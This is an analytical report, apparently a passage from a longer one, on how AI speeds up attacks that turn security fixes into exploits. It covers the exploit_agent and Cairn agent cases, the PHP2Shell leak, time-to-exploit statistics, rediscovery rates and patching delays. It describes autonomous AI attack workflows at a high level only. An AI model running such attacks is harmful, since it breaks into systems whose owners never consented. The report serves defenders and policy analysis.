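Three months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first attackers it had seen automate the whole process from fix to attack. The report appeared in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group's quarterly review of how attackers use AI. Two months earlier, the group had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack systems used on real targets.

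*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, exploit_agent. It used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each announced fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. AI therefore both found and copied the exploits, in the sense that it derived them from other people's fixes.

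Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. Comments in its configuration were in Russian, and the records suggested the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the Google group, called it the first known case of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in. The operator also had scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have been stolen by ordinary methods.

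Neither Riley nor Information Age reports a measured time from fix to attack, or the share of attempts that succeeded. Vanderlee's statement that agents now "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes" describes attacks by agents in general. A system that watches for fixes continuously could start within minutes of an announcement, but that doesn't show how soon exploit_agent had a working exploit.

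Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models than zero-days, because a fix limits how much material the model has to examine. Attackers may also gain by reaching a victim early, since an intruder who controls a machine can try to lock others out. Some scripts on the server removed hidden access tools left by rival attackers. Attackers can therefore compete for access to each victim even when they can all use the same exploit.

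#### PaperCut, where the days are known

The reports on exploit_agent lack timing, but it is available for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. Attackers were already using the flaws together in late August 2026, before the flaws were disclosed. After the disclosure, researchers at the security firm Huntress and elsewhere used language models to produce working exploits within a day, according to Riley. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring firm GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers probably used language models to build their exploits.

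Defenders could therefore reproduce the exploit within a day, and a large campaign was under way within four days. The campaign is good evidence of copying only if its operators were different from the original attackers, which Riley does not establish. Information Age reports that the operators also used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, which takes time even when the exploit is ready.

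An automated attack can find targets quickly and still fail to exploit them. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed an attacker using a DeepSeek model. The model selected targets in minutes, which Unit 42 estimated would have taken a person hundreds of hours. It found three systems running vulnerable software versions, but its attempts to exploit them failed. The attacker also worked by hand, and Unit 42 confirmed break-ins across the manual and automated attempts combined.

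### An unknown flaw found in 11 minutes

Agents can sometimes find a flaw without reading a fix for it. In September 2026 Amazon's investigators found another attacker's server open to the internet, with a record of the attacker's instructions and the agents' output. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the attacker was using Cairn, a free framework that coordinates several AI agents. The attacker gave Cairn the addresses of university servers in East Asia and told it to gain access.

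The agents took 148 actions against one target over 16 hours without success. They also failed on another, after more than six hours of trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They then reached a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images, and found a flaw in the program. Amazon is highly confident that this was a zero-day, because its researchers found no earlier fix, report or mention of the flaw.

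*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program to writing files to the server. They gained full control of the machine later, according to *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (Bureau of AI, 2026). The 11 minutes measure discovery and first use of the flaw rather than a copying lag, because nobody had published anything about the flaw for the agents to copy.

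The figure also covers only the target where the agents succeeded. The campaign lasted about 48 hours, and the agents worked on two other targets for about 22 hours in total without finding a way in. An estimate of how long such agents need to find a new flaw would have to include those failures, as well as any unrecorded campaigns in which other attackers found nothing.

Amazon inferred that the attacker later used the flaw against a second university. The discoverer was reusing its own exploit, so this case doesn't show how long others take to copy one either. The response took much longer than the discovery. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about two days, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 23 November, about 75 days later. The developers had repaired the code after Amazon contacted them, but Bureau of AI reports that they published an advisory while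 the fix was still due in the next release, so readers could learn of the flaw before they could install a repaired version.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that another attacker, a criminal, had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI and planned to use it against many targets. Google found the exploit first and may have prevented the attacks. The more often agents can find flaws without a fix to guide them, the less an attacker gains from waiting for one. But a fix still spares the attacker many hours of fruitless searching, such as the 16 hours Cairn spent on one database.

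### How the average time to exploit fell below zero

Security researchers usually measure attackers' speed by the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first known use in an attack. Individual cases cannot show whether this interval has shortened overall. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Its 2024 report *How Low Can You Go?* gives the averages up to 2023, and its annual *M-Trends* report gives the figure for 2025.

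| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2025 | −7 days |

The figure of minus seven days means that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix. A reader of Schneier's post cited it alongside Madhavapeddy's report in a comment about how fast AI-driven attacks are. The figure is weak evidence of their speed, because nobody can copy an exploit from a fix that does not yet exist.

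Suppose that attackers use a share p of the flaws before the fix, by an average of a days, and use the rest after the fix, by an average of b days. The mean time to exploit is then

(1 − p)b − pa.

If a and b are both 20 days and p is 40%, the mean is 4 days. If p rises to 70% and nothing else changes, the mean falls to −8 days. The mean has dropped by 12 days even though attackers who work from fixes are no faster.

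In Mandiant's data, the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–2022 to 70% (97 of 138) in 2023. Better investigation can also lower the average time to exploit. If investigators discover that attackers first exploited a flaw a month earlier than previously thought, its time to exploit falls by a month.

The 2023 average is also sensitive to outliers. Mandiant excluded 15 that would have raised it from 5 days to 47. The fall from 32 days to 5 is therefore less certain than the table suggests, although the overall direction of the series is clear.

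The 41 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data that attackers first used after a fix are more informative about copying. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the fix, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Those figures predate systems like exploit_agent. The same breakdown for 2026 would give a much better idea than the overall mean of how far AI has shortened the time from fix to attack.

#### Flaws that nobody attacks

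Time to exploit covers only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a minority. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, by Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2020), found that only about 4% of the flaws catalogued between 2013 and 2019 had working exploit code publicly available within a year. Attackers can keep their own code secret and may ignore what others publish, so this figure does not measure how many flaws were attacked. But a typical flaw in that period clearly did not face an attack within days of its disclosure.

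Leaving out flaws that nobody has attacked also makes attacks look faster in recent years. A flaw from 2018 that attackers first used in 2021 counts as a three-year delay in the 2018 average. A flaw from late 2025 that attackers will first use in 2028 is not in the data yet, so the 2025 average includes only the quick cases. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of all disclosed flaws that attackers had used by a fixed number of days after the fix, and comparing years only when that many days have passed for every flaw.

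#### Different starting and stopping points

Some security vendors put the time to exploit at about ten hours, while Mandiant puts it at minus seven days. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because companies can include different flaws, start counting at different points and define exploitation differently. The cases above show how much the choice of events matters. A company can also report a median, which a few very early or very late attacks barely affect.

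| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers share the OCaml fix | First probes reach one website | About 10 minutes |
| Agents map MONAI Label | Agents write files to the server | About 11 minutes |
| Disclosure of the PaperCut flaws | Researchers have working exploits | Within 1 day |
| Disclosure of the PaperCut flaws | GreyNoise tracks a large campaign | 4 days |
| Disclosure of the PaperCut flaws | First known attack | Negative |

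The last three rows concern the same pair of flaws. A vendor that times its own researchers writing an exploit would report less than a day for PaperCut, while Mandiant's measure would be negative. A company that records the first suspicious request to its decoy computers might get a shorter time still, even if that request could not have succeeded.

Many databases date a flaw from the publication of its CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, so administrative delays can move the starting date. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says in a comment quoted by Willison that GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. He therefore releases fixes while the number is still pending.

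Suppose an attacker reads such a fix and uses the flaw 5 days later, and the CVE appears 25 days after the fix. The time to exploit is 5 days if counted from the fix, but −20 days if counted from the CVE. Counting from the CVE makes the flaw look like a zero-day, even though the attacker learned of it from a public fix. As the backlog grows, a measure based on CVE dates can fall even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

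The first attack is also a poor guide to how much harm follows. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), then at the security company Symantec, used records from 11 million computers to trace 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their number rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. All 18 flaws would have a negative time to exploit, which doesn't reflect this later increase. PaperCut seems to have followed a similar course, except that the large campaign was under way within four days.

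## The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, left a much fuller record than the PaperCut flaws. The record includes dates for the discovery, the leak, the fix and the attacks, while nobody has reported when attackers first found the PaperCut flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and it powers about 70% of the websites whose server language the survey company W3Techs can identify. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server running PHP without an account on it.

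### Two years without a fix

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the two flaws to 2024. The Foundation is a non-profit that pays several of PHP's developers. In 2024, outside auditors examined PHP's code for the first time in years. While fixing one of the problems they reported, a developer noticed a weakness in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The developers discussed how an attacker might exploit it, but they found no way that worked and gave priority to problems with clearer consequences.

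The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that officials took no action in 2024. This is harsher than the Foundation's own account, in which the team started repairs but never finished them.

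The flaws affect versions as old as PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so they had probably been in the code for about 12 years before the team noticed the first one.

### A working attack in twelve days

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that connects security researchers with the maintainers of open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, on 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the weakness from 2024. OpenAI reported that root cause the same day, and according to the Foundation it did so independently. The cloud security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

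The news reports differ slightly on who found which flaws. Greig lists the security firm Trail of Bits among those that found the same flaws, but the Foundation says only that Trail of Bits has also been auditing PHP. Greig adds that Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery and exploit.

PHP's developers already knew about the memory weakness, so the audit mainly added proof that an attacker could use it. The Foundation says fixing it became its security staff's top priority from that day. The Foundation also had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it does not credit that scan with finding an attack.

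The release still took another ten weeks. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with a security engineer at the Foundation, explains why. Most users get PHP from a supplier such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each supplier has to prepare its own update from the source code that the PHP project publishes. The team also helped adapt the fix for versions it no longer supports, and it gave companies such as Cloudflare time to write rules that block the attack before it reaches a website. The same mistake could occur in many parts of the code, and overlooking one instance would have meant a second emergency release.

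### The leak

The PHP team planned to release the fix on 22 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives the date as 21 October, probably because the team published its notice after moving the release forward. The table combines the Foundation's timeline with times from Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run software packages, and from firms that operate honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks).

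| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot records an attempt to use the exploit |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
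| 20 October, 21:57 | A honeypot run by the security firm OffSeq receives a request that resembles the exploit |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's honeypots record more attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes packages that contain the fix |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix |

A post on the forum Hacker News gave the CVE numbers and claimed that two flaws of the highest severity let attackers take over servers and affected versions back to PHP 5. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user who wrote the post apologised and said they had wanted to warn others and had not known of any embargo. Other users leaked information too.

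The post contained no technical details, but Calif's video showed the attack working on real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies kept spreading, and the Foundation says it sped up other people's work on exploits. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates its first exploit-like request to about two hours after the video. The sender may have learned from the video or already had the exploit.

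The PHP team brought the release forward by one day but did not publish at once, because suppliers were still preparing their updates and many users would have had no easy way to install the fix. Until then, disconnecting was the only complete protection. CERT-EU, the security emergency team for the European Union's institutions, advised organisations to consider isolating their websites if they could not patch immediately. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, names French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna among the organisations that did so.

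### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

Exploit attempts multiplied as soon as the fix was announced. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total later passed a million.

Most of these attempts probably could not have worked. By 22 October, the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 exploit attempts and probes without finding a confirmed break-in among the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). A day later, dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that they knew of no successful attack. The security company Sophos had reported one but retracted it.

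The main obstacle was a standard protection that places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attack that works in a laboratory usually fails on an ordinary server. The security firm VulnCheck had found a way around it but knew of no other exploit, public or commercial, that could do the same. Dusch had also checked several exploits that people were showing off on social media and found that they worked only on specially modified copies of PHP.

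*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers linked to China had used the exploit on targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and a network connected to the US government. These break-ins may have already happened unnoticed by 23 October, which would make the experts' statements that day wrong, or the attackers may have needed the extra days to build a working exploit.

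### Who broke the embargo

The forum user says they knew of no embargo. Calif published its video by mistake. Chainguard had received the fix in advance and deliberately released it more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation says the early release "disregarded weeks of work by many parties" and let attackers study the fix while other PHP users were waiting for it.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes a post in which Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision. His reasons were that Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, that much about the coming fix was already public, and that several security companies in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks by Tuesday night. He also said that the usual disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attacks have begun, that Chainguard told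 the group immediately, and that anyone could download the fixed packages, not only its customers.

Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit and that the companies had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit". He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc and Adermann may both be right about this if Chainguard told the wider group but not the PHP team, but neither says exactly who was told or when. Barnes sides with the Foundation. Close to 100 suppliers and other companies were keeping to the embargo, and because someone is always probing, no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

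The two sides disagree more about what counts as an attack than about the rule. In its notice, the PHP team reserved the right to release early if details became public or there was evidence of "active exploitation". The honeypot records support Lorenc by showing that people were sending exploit-like requests before Chainguard acted. But nobody has shown that any of these requests could have taken over a real server, which supports Adermann. The damage from the early release is also uncertain. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before. But attempts had begun at least nine hours before Chainguard's packages appeared, and nobody has traced a successful attack to the packages.

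### Three clocks

PHP's developers noticed the memory weakness sometime in 2024, between 19 and 31 months before Calif reported a working attack. There is no evidence that anyone attacked it during that time. The copying lag starts in August 2026, when Calif had a working method, because the weakness was not an exploit until then.

The discoverers' lead is harder to state as one number. Calif had no measurable lead over OpenAI and was 13 days ahead of Wiz. OpenAI and Wiz both reported the problem to PHP's maintainers, so losing that lead did no harm. The first known attempt by a possible attacker came 67 days after Calif's report. If that attempt could not have worked, the copying lag runs until the first real break-in, which happened no later than 28 October, 78 days after the report.

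The first exploit-like request reached OffSeq about 7 hours after the CVE numbers began circulating, and the fix came about 23 hours after they did. For the 16 hours in between, defenders could block suspicious requests, change settings or disconnect their servers, but they could not install an official update. However, few attackers had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers. The difficulty of turning the weakness into a working attack had kept it unused for two years, and also protected many servers for a few days after the leak.

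The closing lag was 71 days if it ends with the release of the fix, but most servers had not installed the fix by then. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one, as Greig reports. Some of the 41 million may have been safe, since a supplier can repair an old version without changing its version number. Still, the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

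### Where the first attempt came from

Amazon found the attempt of 17 October in its honeypot records and announced it only after the fix was out. The attacker cannot have got the exploit from the public leak, because the CVE numbers did not circulate until three days after the attempt. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said it was unclear how the attacker had obtained it.

A private leak is possible. Many people knew about the flaws by then, and an original researcher had told Chainguard the day before that something was coming. Nothing connects that conversation with the attempt, but it shows that information was leaving the group before the public leak.

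Independent rediscovery is also plausible. Chainguard says it found the flaw in one night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. This falls between copying and rediscovery, because Chainguard worked out the flaw itself but had a tip to look in PHP. An attacker without the tip would have had less reason to search PHP that night, but some were probably searching it anyway because it is such an attractive target.

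The sender may not have been an attacker. Amazon suspected one because the request came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, but a researcher testing the exploit discreetly might use the same service. Amazon also could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Comparing the attempt with Calif's exploit might help to show whether the exploit leaked or was discovered separately. A leak would be more likely if the two shared arbitrary details that the attack did not require, while a different method would suggest a separate discovery.

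### Rediscovery before AI agents

Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of how often a second party finds the same flaw. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they used became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL.

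| Time since first discovery | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | – | 13.9% (Android), 12.6% (Chrome) |
| 90 days | Less than 1% | 20% (Android) |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 15–20% (all products) |

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. RAND counted a rediscovery only when someone else made the flaw public, so it missed second finders who kept the flaw secret or reported it privately with no public record. Herr and colleagues used developers' records of reported bugs, where a second report of the same flaw appears as a duplicate even if the public never hears of it.

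The flaws in the two datasets also differed. The group behind RAND's data wanted exploits that would keep working, so it had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Chrome and Android attract many researchers, partly because Google pays for reports, and they tend to find the easier flaws first. In the simple formula for rediscovery, both the number of searchers and each one's chance of success were probably higher for the flaws that Herr and colleagues studied.

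Both estimates probably understate total rediscovery, because neither study could count attackers who kept their discoveries secret. Herr and colleagues' method also misses people who would have found a flaw later if its developer had not fixed it. The RAND figure is the better guide for someone holding a carefully chosen exploit in secret, and the higher figures are better for a maintainer preparing a fix for popular software.

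### Rediscovery with AI

Both studies cover a time when people did most of the searching, so they provide a baseline for judging what AI has changed. PHP took 71 days to fix the problem after Calif reported it. Based on RAND's figures, the chance that someone else would find and publish a given flaw in that time was below 1%. Based on the Android figures, the chance of a second report was between 14% and 20%. OpenAI and Wiz both reported the PHP problem within 13 days.

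One case cannot establish a new rate of rediscovery, particularly one that became famous because the flaw was so serious. The three searches were also less independent than they look. OpenAI paid for the audit and supplied Calif's model, so the two reports on 11 August may show only that similar tools find the same flaw when used on the same code in the same weeks. Wiz's report is better evidence of rediscovery by an unrelated party, since OpenAI says Wiz found both flaws independently.

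Broader figures are suggestive but do not measure the rate either. Between 1 July and mid-October, before releasing the PHP2Shell fix, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team attributes the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research but does not say how many were duplicates. Lorenc said Chainguard was handling hundreds of disclosures a day but gave no count of duplicates. The Linux maintainers who now see duplicates daily have not published a count either, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies using flaws that researchers found with AI.

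The figure to compare with the 2017 studies is the share of flaws that a second party reports within a fixed number of days. The PHP team already groups reports by root cause, so it could probably calculate this share from its own records. A count of duplicate reports would not be enough, because a few obvious flaws can produce most of the duplicates. If ten people report one flaw and nine other flaws each receive one report, 9 of the 19 reports (47%) are duplicates, but only one of the ten flaws had a second finder.

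## What fast copying means for red-teaming and patch timelines

The PHP project released its fix 71 days after Calif reported a working attack, and a day later most PHP servers were still running an affected version. Such delays are common. Verizon's 2026 annual report on how attackers break into organisations found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the typical time to fully fix a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and that the median organisation had about 50% more of them to deal with than a year earlier. The data are from 2025, so they do not show how defenders have coped with the strongest models of 2026.

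### How slowly fixes reach machines

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys gave Verizon. The records cover flaws in CISA's catalogue, all of which attackers were known to be using. Seven days after a flaw was listed, 63% of cases were still open, up from 56%, according to IT Voice. SecurityBrief UK reports that 35% were open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024, and that about 9% stayed open for the long term. Defenders closed 473 million cases in 2025, up from 73 million in 2022, but new ones arrived faster.

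Many attackers therefore don't need a new exploit. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no rise in the use of zero-days by September 2026 and guesses that criminals still earn enough from flaws that are several years old.

A maintainer has to write a fix before anyone can install it. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood, quoted by Willison, said that about three-quarters of the new reports contained something that needed attention, and that they still took up a huge amount of time, even with AI tools to sort them and draft fixes. Identifiers also now take weeks instead of days to arrive.

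In a hypothetical case where 30 reports a month need a fix and a maintainer can finish 20, the backlog grows by ten each month. After six months, 60 reports are waiting, and a new one has to wait three months. A 90-day deadline would then expire before the maintainer had looked at the problem.

Large teams can fix bugs faster. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It moved staff from other work to do this, which a project with one maintainer cannot do. The bug bounty programme of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed because of its backlog, as did one run by HackerOne.

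### From a public fix to an exploit in two days

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the version containing them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much an attacker could gain from that interval. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a Firefox version and everything public on its release day, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The goal was a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

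GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Mozilla had labelled the fixes as ordinary improvements and left out details of the flaws, but the model recognised them from the code, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

The $1,000 leaves out most of the spending, since Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed at about the same total cost. Still, attackers could also build exploits from patches to closed-source software. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected defenders, built 8 working exploits from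 18 Firefox patches and, without source code, 8 from 21 Windows patches.

### Which delay matters most

Suppose developers publish a fix on day 0 and ship it in a weekly release on day 7. In the Qualys data, half of the cases were closed after roughly 16 days, so half of the machines have the fix on day 23. If an attacker needs two days to turn the public fix into an exploit, the exposure from the first attack until half of the machines are safe is

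7 + 16 − 2 = 21 days.

The table changes one delay at a time, then two together.

| Case | Public fix to exploit | Public fix to release | Release to half installed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 days | 7 days | 16 days | 21 days |
| Attacker needs no time at all | 0 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Attacker needs a month | 30 | 7 | 16 | None |
| Fix becomes public only on release | 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
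| Half of machines update in two days | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Public on release, and half update in two days | 2 | 0 | 2 | None |

Faster attackers created this exposure. If an exploit took a month to develop, half of the machines would have been patched in time. But attackers now need only two days, so getting even faster can add at most two more days of exposure. Installing the patch is the longest remaining delay, and shortening it to two days would reduce exposure by twice as much as keeping the fix private until release.

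The figures come from different settings. Qualys measures organisations, and self-updating browsers probably get a fix to half their users sooner. Qualys also counts from the date CISA lists a flaw, which can be some time after the fix. The example leaves out the slower half of the machines, which matter just as much to their owners, and zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists.

### Changes to disclosure and release

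#### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The team set these periods in 2021.

The case for shortening the 90 days is that secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. In the 2017 study of Android, a second party reported 20% of flaws within 90 days. If rediscovery were ten times as fast today, that share would reach 20% in nine days and almost 90% by day 90. The factor of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the current rate, but the same-day reports of Linux and PHP flaws suggest that the rate has risen.

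But a shorter deadline doesn't necessarily make a fix quicker to produce. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to repair every instance of the mistake and give suppliers time to prepare. With a 30-day limit, they would have had to publish an incomplete repair or let the details become public before any repair was available. A short deadline is easier to justify for a large company that can update its users' machines itself than for a volunteer with a three-month queue.

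In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it was in and when the deadline would expire. It wanted to alert companies that build on other people's code and often pick up fixes late. The announcements leave out technical details, but Chainguard found the PHP flaw overnight after a tip that named little more than the product. Attackers may now learn where to search from announcements that looked harmless in 2025.

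#### Private development and release without discussion

A project can write and test its fix in private and publish the code together with the release. In the example, this cuts the exposure from 21 days to 14. The Firefox experiment is good evidence that the interval between publishing a fix's code and releasing it is dangerous, and Ament and colleagues recommend closing it. They also advise developers not to publish fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

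The drawback is that fewer people check the fix, and a fix can cause new damage, as some of PHP's early drafts would have done. Releasing without any discussion gains the same seven days but is even riskier, because it also skips the private review. Neither approach hides anything after release, as the Windows results show.

Open-source projects differ in how they handle bug reports. The Linux kernel's developers now handle bugs found with AI in public because they assume other people have found them too. The OCaml security team still asks for private reports of serious flaws, and decides on an embargo based on how severe the flaw is, how many people use the software and whether another project is already responding. Mozilla keeps bug reports closed until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). It has also released new versions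 more often since September, and Firefox and Chrome now both ship weekly. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to produce an exploit still has most of the week to use it.

#### Automatic updates and temporary blocks

Automatic updates shorten the longest delay in the example, but a bad update then reaches everyone before anybody notices. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first, though each stage of the rollout gives attackers more time to attack the rest. Hospitals and factories often cannot restart their equipment whenever a fix arrives.

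A filter in front of a website can block an attack while the software behind it stays unpatched. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Anil Madhavapeddy, whose website was probed ten minutes after an OCaml fix appeared, proposes such filters along with private development and continuous releases. Cloudflare used such filters against the PHP attacks, but hardly any of those attempts could have worked on an ordinary server, so the case does not show how many break-ins the filters prevented.

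#### Tighter government deadlines

Under a 2021 directive, US federal agencies normally have two weeks to fix a recent flaw once CISA adds it to its catalogue. CISA can set a shorter deadline, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix network equipment.

Two weeks is already a little less than the 16 days organisations took to close half of their cases. A three-day limit for every listed flaw would keep more machines safe if agencies met it, but Verizon's report found "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". Staff who rush to fix a flaw on an isolated machine have less time for one that anyone on the internet can reach. One-day limits for a few exposed systems therefore seem more realistic than a short limit for everything, though no study here compares the two.

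### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Both are meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. This head start ends when an equally capable model becomes available without restrictions. An open-weight model is the clearest case because its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use.

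| Source | Open-weight model | Estimated lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

Lee and Barry (2026) give the first estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The others come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

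Epoch AI's longer estimate may not conflict with the others. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) score GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Those two models were six to seven months old when Epoch AI compared them with GLM-5.3 in October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, only four to five months after them. AISI counts from release to release, which is more useful here because attackers could use GLM-5.3 as soon as it came out. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

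AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders, so real attacks are harder than those in the tests. The true lag could be slightly shorter than measured, because AISI's researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

#### What defenders did with the time

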